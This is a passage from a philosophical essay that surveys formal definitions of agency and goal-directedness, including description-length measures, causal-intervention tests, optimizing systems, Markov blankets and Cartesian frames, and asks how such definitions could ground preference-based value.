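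MacDermott and colleagues guard against trivial goals by letting the theorist choose which variables a goal may concern. If goals may concern the system's own actions, every deterministic system can get the maximum score. Restricting goals to the effects of those actions, such as where the cheese ends up, rules out many trivial goals. Any goal that the system can't affect scores zero.

However, Orseau and colleagues compare goals with a rival mechanical description, a device, whereas MacDermott and colleagues' measure compares them with pure chance. Suppose a marble always rolls towards the bottom of a bowl. If a modeller treats its direction as a decision between two options, the marble gets the full 0.69 for wanting to be at the bottom. We would rather say that it obeys the laws of motion, but the measure doesn't consider that explanation.

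MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the score for the true goal also fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But when the algorithm searched for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed high. An agent whose goal is to reach any of the squares goes to the nearest, so it looks as if the nearest is its only goal.

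They also prove that if all of a system's influence on one variable passes through a second, the system looks at least as goal-directed towards the second as towards the first. If the woman can influence whether she catches her train only by getting to the station, she will seem at least as keen to reach the station as to catch the train. This makes goals easier to detect, since we don't have to wait for the distant result. But a theorist who credited her with every goal the measure found would count her means as well as her ends.

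Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. In one of their examples, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every route is equally good, so searching looks the same as wandering. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero, but this isn't a strong objection, because they say that a low score may reflect a lack of evidence rather than a lack of goals.

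Their point about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse's run through the maze fits a desire for this piece of cheese, for any cheese, or for an end to its hunger. Dennett might reply that there need not be a precise answer about which of these it wants. In *True Believers* he imagines a customer who orders baked beans and has to say how many, to show that language often forces people to state a more specific desire than they had. This seems right about people, but it means that a utility function is more precise than the desire it is supposed to represent.

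Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a maze with a second mouse. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To decide, we have to know whether it is reasoning about a rival. The usual methods require us to specify a game, including whether the mice are cooperating, so we would have to assume that the second mouse is a player before we could find out whether the first one is.

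### Are the patterns really there?

Realists object that the intentional stance makes agency depend on what an observer finds useful. They hold that whether someone has a belief is as much an objective fact about her as whether she has a virus. The objection is especially strong when value is defined by agency. Someone who could calculate the movement of every particle wouldn't need the woman's desires to predict how her arm will move. If having desires meant that describing her as having them was useful, then relative to him she would have none, and it isn't clear why he should count her when working out what is good. Orseau and colleagues accept part of this objection. They call their probability subjective and say that it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

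Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, replies that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing it bit by bit, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". His example uses frames of 900 dots, arranged in alternating black and white bars, with different amounts of random noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. When there is little noise, it is shorter to describe the bars and then list the exceptions. If the noise flips 1% of the dots, an efficient code needs about 73 bits for the exceptions. At 25% it needs about 730, which is still a saving. At 50% it needs all 900, so the bars no longer count as a real pattern in the frame.

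By this standard, a pattern still exists even if some observer doesn't need it. The observer who tracks every particle would be like someone who reads the frame dot by dot. All his predictions would be right, but he would miss the bars. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage in which Dennett says that patterns of belief and desire absorb physical disturbances. If the taxi doesn't stop, the woman takes the bus and still gets to the station, through a different set of movements.

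We can apply the test to the triangle because the scores that Orseau and colleagues report also measure the length of a description. Listing 25 moves one by one would score 34.7. Describing the triangle as a device that runs in circles scores 18.01, so the circling counts as a real pattern. Describing it as an agent scores 37.48, which is longer than listing the moves. This result doesn't depend on whether anyone finds goals helpful, but it does depend on which goals and devices are on the lists.

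Dennett's criterion also gives the best answer so far to the objection that any system maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does. Dennett argues that giving a frame a name, such as F, does not make its description short, because a general system needs a name for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, and the average name would be about as long as the list of dots. Likewise, the trivial utility function has to contain all the behaviour it is meant to explain. Both the landslide and the chess champion have such a function, but the champion's behaviour also has a much shorter description.

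Philosophers disagree about how realist this makes Dennett. He calls his view mild realism and places it between Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are structures in the brain and Richard Rorty's view that the pattern exists only for the observer. Millhouse (2021) finds the commitment to realism unclear and proposes a stricter test, in which a short program should be able to compute the interpretation that maps the physical system to the pattern. This would help against far-fetched interpretations, which supply most of the pattern themselves. McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, raises the different problem of how to tell which of the many patterns in data are evidence of a phenomenon in the world. He had criticised an earlier account for offering no coherent way to do this.

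The triangle's slow trip to the blue balloon illustrates this. Listing its 66 moves would score 91.5, while the agent description scores 72.04 and the device description 83.53. Both descriptions are shorter than the list, so both patterns are real. The agent description is better, but Dennett's criterion doesn't say that only the best description counts. Similarly, each of the three housemates deciding about a dog may have desires that are real patterns in what he or she does, and the household may have a policy of its own that is a real pattern in what they do together. A theorist who counted every such pattern as an agent would still count Ann twice, once as herself and once as part of the household.

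## Can agents be recognised by how they respond to changed consequences?

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, the AI researcher Daniel Filan (2018) argues against a common kind of definition, under which a system optimises for a goal to the extent that the goal is achieved much better than it would be if the system didn't exist or behaved at random. If we took the cap off a bottle of water or drilled a hole in it, the water would spill or evaporate. The definition therefore makes the cap an excellent optimiser for keeping the water in, although nobody thinks the cap is trying to do that.

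The cap no longer qualifies if we ask instead how well a goal explains its behaviour, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description. Filan is uneasy about this reply, since a system might optimise badly in complicated ways that are still easy to predict from its source code. He therefore adds a second example, his liver, which is hard to describe. Without it he would be dead and earning nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to imagine anything the liver could do that would raise his bank balance much further. But it would be wrong to say it is optimising his bank balance.

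Tests of this kind can also miss real optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan borrows a type of case philosophers use to argue that someone can be responsible for an act she couldn't have avoided. Suppose a gardener waters her tomatoes every evening, and a neighbour would secretly water them if she ever forgot. The test measures how much difference she makes, not what she is trying to do. Since the tomatoes would do just as well without her, it wrongly implies that she isn't optimising for them.

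Filan thinks a better definition should refer to a system's inner workings. For example, he can tell that a gradient ascent program optimises without running it, because he can see that each step improves its objective a bit. In a later review of his post, he said he knew of no definition that did this in general. Xu and Rivera have since trained classifiers to detect goal-directedness from the internal activations of AI models. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this approach also has trouble distinguishing one goal from a slightly more specific one.

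### Returning after a disturbance

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines optimization by outward behaviour but requires more than a good outcome. An *optimizing system* tends to move from any of a large set of configurations, its *basin of attraction*, into a much smaller *target set*, even if something disturbs it on the way.

Flint gives the example of a program that finds √2 by starting from a guess x and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, it still finds √2, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Overwriting the guess with 0 would make the program stop there, because the slope of the function is zero at that point, so Flint's claim that any number would do is not quite right.

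| System | Basin | Target set | After a disturbance | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped bottle of water | water inside | water inside | a molecule outside doesn't go back in | no |
| Moving billiard balls | – | – | they stop somewhere else | no |
| Ball in a valley | ball anywhere in the valley | ball at the bottom | it rolls down again | yes |
| Growing tree | any living tree or seed | fully grown tree | it regrows, even from a stump | yes |
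| Ball in a valley, with a robot that wants it at the bottom | ball anywhere in the valley | ball at the bottom | the robot lifts it over barriers | yes, more robustly |

The bottle doesn't meet the definition because its target set is no smaller than its basin. The definition also gives us a reason to reject the claim that every system aims at exactly what happens to it. If we move one of the billiard balls, they come to rest in a different arrangement, so the old arrangement wasn't a target.

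The ball in the valley is a problem for finding agents this way. *Defining optimization* points out that most definitions of optimisation count anything that settles into a stable state, including extremely simple systems, although people are interested in optimisation because it is unusual or impressive. If a target is a preference, the ball would prefer the bottom of the valley. Flint doesn't claim this, and says that optimising systems form a larger class than goal-directed agents.

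Flint also refuses to say which part of a system does the optimising. Asking whether the liver does it is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Unlike a robot and a ball, a tree can't be divided into something that optimises and something that is optimised. This is a reasonable way to study physical systems, but summing satisfied preferences requires knowing whose preferences they are.

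Flint suggests that agency may be related to retargetability. A system is *retargetable* if a microscopic change would give it a different target. Changing a sign in the robot's code could make it push the ball uphill, but no tiny change to a ball will make it roll to a new destination. The tree is in between, because retargeting it would require changing the genes in all its cells at once. Kenton and colleagues object that it isn't clear how to use retargetability to locate decisions, since a change almost anywhere in a system will alter the outcome.

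### What would it do if its actions had other effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent by this definition, and neither is the bottle cap.

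This definition improves on the approach of Orseau and colleagues, who ask how much a goal shortens the description of a system's behaviour. If a mouse chooses only once between left and right, "it goes right" is already about as short as a description can be, so no goal could shorten it. But we can still ask whether the mouse would have gone left if the cheese had been there. Kenton and colleagues add that looking only at what a system actually does may lead us to count things that succeed by accident, like the rock, as agents.

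The definition also distinguishes the woman raising her arm from her pupils narrowing. If taxis stopped responding to raised arms and she knew it, she would use her phone instead. But her pupils would go on narrowing in the sun even if this began to harm her eyes. Frankfurt's account could exclude the reflex only by requiring that the woman herself guide the movement, whereas we can apply this definition without first knowing whether she does.

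Effects that someone doesn't know about are a less clear case. The man who flipped a switch and alerted a burglar would have flipped it whether or not the burglar was there, but if he had known about the burglar, he might have left the light off. Kenton and colleagues' test makes the agent aware of the change, so it shows what he would respond to if informed, which may not be what moved him at the time. That could be an advantage for a definition of value, since people often want things only because they don't know what those things lead to.

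### A mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues use causal graphs to turn the definition into a procedure. A *causal graph* consists of variables joined by arrows. For example, an arrow from the weather to a barometer's needle means the weather directly influences the needle. We test for an arrow with an *intervention*, which means setting a variable ourselves, regardless of its usual causes. Turning the needle by hand doesn't change the weather, so there is no arrow from the needle to the weather.

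Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The ordinary arrows run from D to X and from X to U.

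If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

and if it chooses left, with 1 minus that probability. Changing the ice or the position of the cheese changes the best choice:

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
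| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

A mouse that always turned right would do as well as any other in the conditions of the top or bottom row, so we couldn't tell it from a mouse that wanted the cheese. We could tell them apart in the two middle rows, where a mouse that wanted the cheese would turn left.

Each ordinary variable has a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on whatever influences it. The mechanism variable is p for the mouse's position, q for its utility, and the mouse's policy for its choice. Picking up the mouse on one trial and putting it on the left changes its position without changing any mechanism. Changing the ice on every trial changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about that change from experience.

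The procedure has four steps:

1. **Find the arrows.** Choose two variables, hold all the others fixed by intervention, and vary one of the pair. If the other responds, draw an arrow to it. Among the mechanisms, this yields an arrow from the ice to the mouse's policy and another from the cheese to the policy.
2. **Separate ends from means.** Make the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for instance by handing it out at random. The mouse no longer has any reason to adapt to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Utility has no further effects in this graph to cut off, so the policy's response to the cheese passes this step.
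3. **Check that the choice matters.** Make the mouse's position independent of its choice, for instance by carrying it to a random square. Its choice no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, and its policy stops responding to where the cheese is. It had been adapting because of what its choice would bring about.
4. **Label the variables.** An arrow between mechanisms that passes both checks is *terminal*. If a terminal arrow runs from one variable's mechanism to another's, the variable it starts from is a utility and the variable it leads to is a decision.

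For the mouse, only the arrow from the cheese to the policy is terminal, so D is a decision and U is a utility. This arrow points in the opposite direction to the ordinary ones, which lead from the choice to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues connect this with Scott Garrabrant's idea that agents are ways for the future to influence the past, through the agents' models of the future.

The second step is especially useful for a definition based on preferences. By MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the woman who wanted to catch a train seemed at least as keen to reach the station as to catch the train. But if the train collected her from wherever she was, she would stop caring how to get to the station. A theorist who used Kenton and colleagues' procedure could therefore count catching the train as one of her preferences without also counting reaching the station.

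### A guarantee with conditions

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, the procedure correctly identifies every decision and utility and assigns them to the right agents. Agents must always choose optimally and must not switch between equally good policies for no reason. It must also be possible to impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its causes, and for agents to find out about it.

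Another assumption, that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows, rules out false positives by stipulation. Suppose a river divides into two channels, and silt gradually blocks whichever one carries most of the water, so the river shifts to the other. If the flow scoured the left channel instead of silting it up, the river would settle there. The river's route seems to adapt to its consequences, and it would stop adapting if those consequences no longer depended on the route. Unless we already know that the river makes no decisions, the procedure might count it as an agent that prefers clear channels.

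The remaining assumption is that two decisions belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, directly or through other variables. Kenton and colleagues show that this fails when a robot and a human share a utility, because the procedure attributes all their decisions to a single agent. They hope that later work will fix this. Until then, the procedure can't correctly count agents who want the same thing. If Ann and Ben cared about the same outcome, a sum over agents would include them only once, and they would double their influence by disagreeing.

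The procedure can also miss agents. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, the first agent's choice affects only the second agent's utility, and the second agent's choice affects the first's utility. The first agent could benefit by adopting a policy that the second would respond to, but the procedure classifies the first agent's decision as a chance event. Threats and promises often work like this, so the omission matters for a definition based on what agents would agree to.

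### Which variables to include

Someone has to choose the variables before the procedure can begin. Kenton and colleagues show how much the result depends on this choice with an example involving a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
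| Thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

They defend all three results. Even if we leave out the blueprint, for instance, somebody still decided to make this kind of thermometer to get correct readings. That seems fair as long as we remember the designer. But a theorist who knew only the variables in the second model could conclude that the thermometer wants to be correct.

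Leaving a variable out of a model can also hide a preference. Suppose a woman always tells the truth, whether it brings her praise or punishment. If the model includes only praise and punishment, she never appears to adapt, so she doesn't look like an agent. If we add a variable for whether her listener ends up with a true belief, we may find that she does adapt, and would say "no" instead of "yes" to a listener who took "no" to mean "yes".

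The number of agents can also change with the level of detail. In one type of AI system, an "actor" aims to choose actions that a "critic" rates highly, and the critic aims to predict the actor's rewards accurately. Kenton and colleagues find two agents with different utilities when they include all the variables, but only one agent when they include fewer. They regard the one-agent description as an accurate account of the same system.

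MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom had worked on *Discovering Agents*, later criticised it for not defining what makes a variable a mechanism. We can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the description that includes them. They also object that the procedure gives a yes-or-no answer and isn't practical to apply. But they concede that their own measure may not be reliable in new circumstances, and that interventions like Kenton and colleagues' might help to distinguish a true goal from one that only happened to fit the old circumstances.

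*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) generalises the point about variables. Sometimes two choices of causal variables are equally plausible but only one reveals an agent. Better experiments won't settle whether there is an agent in those cases, because the disagreement is about which variables to experiment on.

### Including whatever made the system

If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep turning it on and the room would get colder. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

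Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy is fixed and generally won't adapt. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

Readers of Filan's post made a similar point about the bottle cap. The cap looks purposeful because it was made by people who wanted to keep water in bottles. The sum of satisfied preferences already includes the manufacturer's, so we can leave out the cap.

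The test is harder to apply to things that evolved. If leaning towards the light stopped providing a tree with energy, the tree would presumably go on leaning, but natural selection would eventually favour trees that grew differently. The tree alone would fail the test, but it might pass if we include its evolutionary history. The same is true of the woman's pupils. But if we include evolutionary history, we come close to counting evolution as an agent to which we owe something, and hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, as niplav noted.

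The essay *Optimisation* distinguishes behaviour guided by predictions about how to achieve an outcome from behaviour selected for achieving it. A theorist could exclude trees and the pupils of eyes by counting only predictive systems as agents. But the essay adds that behaviour often involves both prediction and selection, and that every predictive system emerged from selection. The woman predicts that raising her arm will bring a taxi, while selection may have shaped her liking for warm, dry places. If we include her evolutionary history, we might say that she has a goal of having descendants, even though she may not want any.

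Some definitions of an agent don't require its policy to adapt. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an agent as a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A fixed policy can qualify if it achieves enough of the goals we give it. A thermostat with a dial seems to meet a very modest version of this definition, because we can set it to 18 or 21 degrees and it will keep the room at either temperature. Someone who defines value by preferences would then have to ask whether the target is the thermostat's preference or that of whoever turned the dial.

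*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises a more general doubt about using behaviour. It accepts that how a system would behave in other circumstances matters, since a card player who loses may have played better than her opponent and would probably have won with different cards. But modern thermostats use predictions to reach their targets, and some accounts based on what a system can do would class the more complex ones as agents. On this view, neither what a system does nor what it could do is enough to make it an agent. Kenton and colleagues could reply that such a thermostat would still fail their test if it couldn't cope with a rewired heater. One that could cope would be a more serious challenge, since an engineer could build it without anyone thinking that it deserved a share of the good.

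### A world that nobody can experiment on

Nobody changes how the physical world works from outside it to see which parts adapt. Kenton and colleagues assume that experimental data are available, and leave open when we could discover agents by observation alone. Inside a world, we could look for cases that resemble experiments, such as similar mice on icy and dry floors. But we would have to decide which mice were similar enough, and if the world had only one mouse on an unchanging floor, we would have nothing to compare.

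In a world like the Game of Life, a theorist who knew the rule could calculate what would happen if the mouse's choices had different consequences. The mouse slides because of how matter is arranged on the floor, so the theorist could change those consequences by changing some of the cells around the mouse. He would then apply the same rule to the altered grid and compare the results. Kenton and colleagues suggest using the procedure in thought experiments and in software simulations where experiments are easy to run.

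Here we keep an entity the same and change its surroundings, whereas Biehl and Polani test for actions by keeping the surroundings the same and asking whether a different entity could have been there. Both tests require someone to have already decided which cells belong to the entity.

The entity must also be able to find out about the change. A mouse can learn from repeated trials, but it isn't obvious how to inform a glider that its path now leads somewhere else. If the glider carries on as before, it may not be an agent, or it may be an agent that didn't detect the change. Placing a block in front of it helps only if we know what it can detect and at what distance.

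Even with a perfect calculation, a definition based on preferences could rate one world higher than another although exactly the same events happen in both, which is odd. Suppose the two worlds' rules differ only for arrangements of cells that never occur, and each world contains a mouse that turns right and finds cheese. In the first world the mouse would have turned left if the cheese had been on the left, and in the second it would have turned right whatever happened. Only the first world contains an agent that got what it wanted, so the definition could rate that world higher. Some people will reject any definition that allows this. Someone who accepts it can reply that the second mouse is like the rock in the pipe, and that we can't tell success from luck without asking what would have happened otherwise.

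## Where does one agent end, and who decides?

To test whether something is an agent, we first have to decide where it ends. The obvious boundary for the woman hailing a taxi seems to be her skin, but it is less clear whether her glasses or the bacteria in her gut count as part of her. A firm has no skin to serve as a boundary. Some theorists hope to use statistics to find where an agent ends.

### What a blanket screens off

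The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the *Markov blanket* in 1988 as an aid to reasoning about probabilities. A blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, in the sense that once we know the blanket, the outside tells us nothing more about the inside:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a version of Pearl's burglar alarm. The alarm can be set off by a burglar or the neighbour's cat moving in the house, or by a power surge. A neighbour, John, has promised to phone if he hears it, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when there is no alarm. The blanket around John's call consists of the alarm and his tinnitus. If we know about both, learning that there was a burglar doesn't change our estimate of whether John will phone.

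The blanket around the movement is larger and contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and, more surprisingly, the power surge, which has no effect on whether anything moves. Suppose movement and a surge each have an independent probability of 0.1, and the alarm goes off exactly when at least one of them occurs. Given the alarm, the probability of movement is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. It falls back to 0.1 if we then learn that there was a surge, and rises to 1 if we learn that there wasn't. A variable's blanket therefore includes its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects.

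Pearl's blankets show which variables we can ignore when estimating another one. Every variable in the network has a blanket, including John's phone call, which nobody thinks is an agent.

### Friston's soup

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave Markov blankets a much larger role in his *free energy principle*. It describes living things as minimising free energy, which is roughly an upper limit on how surprising their sensations are. In this theory, the blanket is the organism's boundary, with *sensory states*, through which the world affects the inside, and *active states*, through which the inside affects the world. Kirchhoff and colleagues, whom Bruineberg and colleagues quote, conclude that we can think of any system with a Markov blanket as at least a rudimentary agent, which gathers evidence for its own existence.

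Friston's best-known demonstration, from 2013, is a simulated "primordial soup". Particles drift in a viscous fluid and affect one another at short range through Newtonian and electrochemical forces. A third of them can't exert electrochemical forces on the others. Once the soup has settled, Friston draws a network with an arrow from each particle to every particle it affects electrochemically. He takes the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and uses the arrows to find their blanket. The blanket particles turn out to surround the eight, much as a membrane surrounds a cell.

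Bruineberg and colleagues find the membrane unsurprising, because densely packed particles that affect only their neighbours will have those neighbours as a blanket. They also ask why the network leaves out the Newtonian forces, and point out that a different threshold for drawing an arrow would have produced a very different network. Friston also chose the number eight. Friston and colleagues have since stated some of the missing assumptions.

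Bruineberg and colleagues mainly object that Friston mistakes a feature of the model for a feature of the world. A map shows rivers, which exist in the landscape, and contour lines, which only help us read the map. They think that Markov blankets began as contour lines and that Friston's followers now treat them as rivers. They propose calling the statistical tools "Pearl blankets" and the supposed physical boundaries "Friston blankets". They argue that the success of Pearl blankets is no evidence that Friston blankets exist.

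We can see the difficulty in the Game of Life. In any five-by-five patch of cells, the outer ring has 16 cells and the middle has nine, none of which touches a cell beyond the ring. If we know the current state of the ring and the middle, nothing further out helps us predict the middle's next state. The ring screens off the middle in this way whether the middle contains a glider or is empty. When the glider moves out of the patch, the ring stays where it is, so we need some other reason to follow the glider.

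### Replies to the objection

Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, makes two replies. The first is that both kinds of blanket are the same mathematical object in different settings. Similarly, 1 is the same number in the natural numbers and the real numbers, even though only the reals have other numbers between 1 and 2. This may be right about the mathematics, but it doesn't help much. If an object's properties change with the setting, we can't assume that blankets will do for biologists what they do for statisticians.

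The second reply is that the free energy principle is physics and not metaphysics. Ramstead recommends instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are useful but literally false. On this view, a scientist who models an organism's boundary as a Markov blanket doesn't claim to have found a boundary that exists in nature. Scientists still have to test the model against evidence, and they can replace it with a better one. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, also resist the sharp distinction and prefer a continuum from instrumental to ontological readings.

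Instrumentalism is a respectable answer for a biologist but a poor one for anyone who wants boundaries to determine whose consent matters, because they would have to tell the patient that her claim against the mugger rests on a useful fiction. Even if the fiction fits the evidence unusually well, the fit depends on which evidence is chosen. Bruineberg and colleagues note that a scientist chooses the level of analysis when she chooses which data to explain, and a study of tissues will favour different boundaries from a study of families.

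Other commentators went further than Bruineberg and colleagues. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", on the grounds that a thinker has to represent its own boundary to work out what its actions do. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) denies that Friston blankets can achieve what their proponents want, even if we accept them. *There is no “inference within a model”* argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for settling philosophical disputes over where the mind ends.

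Claims by the principle's supporters cause as much trouble for this use of blankets as the critics' objections do. *On Bayesian mechanics* defends the view that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets, and reports that for a very general class of random systems the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the system grows. Allen and Friston, in *From cognitivism to autopoiesis*, call a blanket's boundaries "essentially relative and variable" and describe an organism as a near-infinite regress of blankets within blankets. If these claims are right, having a blanket can't distinguish the woman from her liver, her family or a puddle, and a theorist who counted everything with a blanket would again be counting nearly everything.

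### Boundaries that something keeps up

Andrew Critch's essays on boundaries, from 2022, start from the same idea but ask for more. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and a national border. He divides the world into four parts: the inside or "viscera" (V), the active part of the boundary (A), the passive part (P) and the environment (E). Influence should flow out through the active part and in through the passive part. Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leaks in bits. The inward leak at a given step is

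I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

or how much the environment tells us about the next state of the inside and the active part, beyond what we could already work out from the organism's own present state. A similar formula measures what gets out without passing through the active part. A shout that wakes a sleeper comes in through her ears and needn't count as a leak, but an X-ray that damages a cell in her liver does.

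Critch also requires the boundary and the inside to jointly make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going. A living cell does this when it repairs its membrane, but the ring of 16 cells in the Game of Life does not. Like the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, and unlike a Markov blanket alone, this requirement gives a reason why a breach might be bad for what is inside.

Boundaries could also help definitions based on agreement. What people will agree to depends on what happens if they don't, and bargaining theory usually takes that fallback as given. Critch suggests that boundaries can help specify it. For instance, if two neighbours can't settle on a shared garden, each keeps to his own side of the fence.

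For someone starting from physics, though, the requirement about decisions brings back the problem the boundary was supposed to solve, because they have to recognise decision-making before they can recognise the boundary. They must also decide how large a leak is too large. And because families and nations maintain boundaries too, the account allows for agents made of other agents.

### The winger and the team

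In Scott Garrabrant's theory of *Cartesian frames*, a frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of an option and an environment (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021, *Cartesian Frames*). We can write a frame as a table with the agent's options as rows and the environments as columns. Different frames can describe the same possible worlds, and the theory doesn't single out one correct boundary between agent and environment.

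Rohin Shah illustrates this with a sports team. We can treat the whole team as one agent, with the other team and the pitch as its environment, or we can treat a single player as the agent, in which case her teammates are part of her environment.

Suppose a football winger can cross the ball to the near post or the far post. Her striker can run to either post, and an opposing defender can cover either. If the cross and the run don't meet, the chance is missed. If they meet where the defender is, he blocks the shot, and if they meet where he isn't, there is a goal. With the two attackers as one agent, the frame is:

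| | Defender near | Defender far |
|---|---|---|
| **Cross near, run near** | blocked | goal |
| **Cross near, run far** | missed | missed |
| **Cross far, run near** | missed | missed |
| **Cross far, run far** | goal | blocked |

With the winger alone as the agent, it is:

| | Run near, defender near | Run near, defender far | Run far, defender near | Run far, defender far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
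| **Cross near** | blocked | goal | missed | missed |
| **Cross far** | missed | missed | goal | blocked |

Both tables describe the same eight combinations, but the agents in them have different powers. The pair can make sure that the cross and the run meet, but the winger can't, because each of her rows includes a missed chance. A theorist who valued agents' power over results would find power that belongs to the pair but to neither member.

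The number of options also depends on how detailed the worlds are. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two acts as the same if they lead to the same world in every environment. The two middle rows of the first table are identical, so the pair has three acts. If the table also recorded where the ball went, the pair would have four.

A *subagent* in this theory can be a part of a larger agent, as the winger is part of the team, or the same agent after a commitment. If the winger promises to always cross to the near post, she becomes an agent with one row instead of two. According to *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, a committed agent has fewer options, while a player has less refined options than her team. When the winger decides to cross near, for example, two team plans are still possible.

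None of this explains where the options come from. Garrabrant and colleagues start by assuming that an agent can freely choose from a set of actions, and Shah warns against expecting the theory to find agents inside something like a neural network. The paper's own example illustrates this. A driver can take the seaside road or the highway, and the weather may be rainy, cloudy or sunny. Swapping the rows and columns gives an equally valid frame in which the weather picks one of three options and the driver is part of its environment.

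Fixed laws are as much of a problem for options as they were for moves. In a frame for a Game of Life with a given starting grid, every entry would be the same history, so the agent would have only one act. To give it more, we would have to include other possible worlds, and we would choose which ones.

### Is every frame as good as any other?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a *reference frame*. They adapt four marks of agency from Barandiaran and colleagues (having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having goals, and adapting one's behaviour to them) and argue that each depends on an arbitrary prior commitment. A reference frame is a set of these commitments, so it includes more than a Cartesian frame, which has no standard for goals.

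For the boundary, they cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, who may be using it as part of himself or handling it as an object. Similarly, we could draw the boundary of a learning program around its entire neural network or only the last few layers, and the best policy can change with that choice. These examples show that there is often more than one good boundary, but some boundaries are still bad. A boundary around the person's left foot and a passing pigeon, for example, would be useless for predicting either of them and would serve no one's purpose.

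The second mark is being the source of one's actions. A wall hit by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall, whereas a bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats. Abel and colleagues rely here on Kenton and colleagues' finding that the result depends on which variables we include. But someone who left out the wrecking ball and concluded that the wall had knocked itself down would be wrong, and we could prove it by stopping the ball. The thermometer and its blueprint were a better case for frame-dependence, because each choice of variables there gave a defensible answer.

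Goals are harder because any behaviour fits some goal. A rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, and Abel and colleagues are right that we need a further principle to rule this out. But "arbitrary" seems too strong a word for the choice of principle, since we can give reasons for it. For example, a principle that lets us credit the rock with any goal we like makes the word "goal" useless for telling systems apart, which is what we wanted it for. Such reasons may still leave us with several acceptable principles, and our verdict on borderline cases will then depend on which one we use.

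The argument about adaptivity is the weakest because it relies on two meanings of "adaptive". A policy that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive in the sense that its output changes with its input, but not in the sense that its rule changes. People who disagree about whether an ordinary thermostat is adaptive can agree that it reacts to the temperature and doesn't learn from experience. They still have to decide which of these two abilities agency requires.

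A frame-dependent claim can still be wrong. Speed, for example, depends on a frame. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and we can be mistaken about either. Physicists can convert one speed into the other, and whether the passenger bumps into a trolley doesn't depend on which they use.

Agency-based definitions of value have no such conversion. Abel and colleagues haven't yet defined reference frames mathematically, and they leave open how to choose one, though they mention Dennett's idea of choosing whichever is most useful for prediction or explanation. That would settle many scientific questions, but two equally useful frames can contain different numbers of agents, so we may favour different policies depending on which frame we use to add up what the agents want.

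### Three directors and a firm

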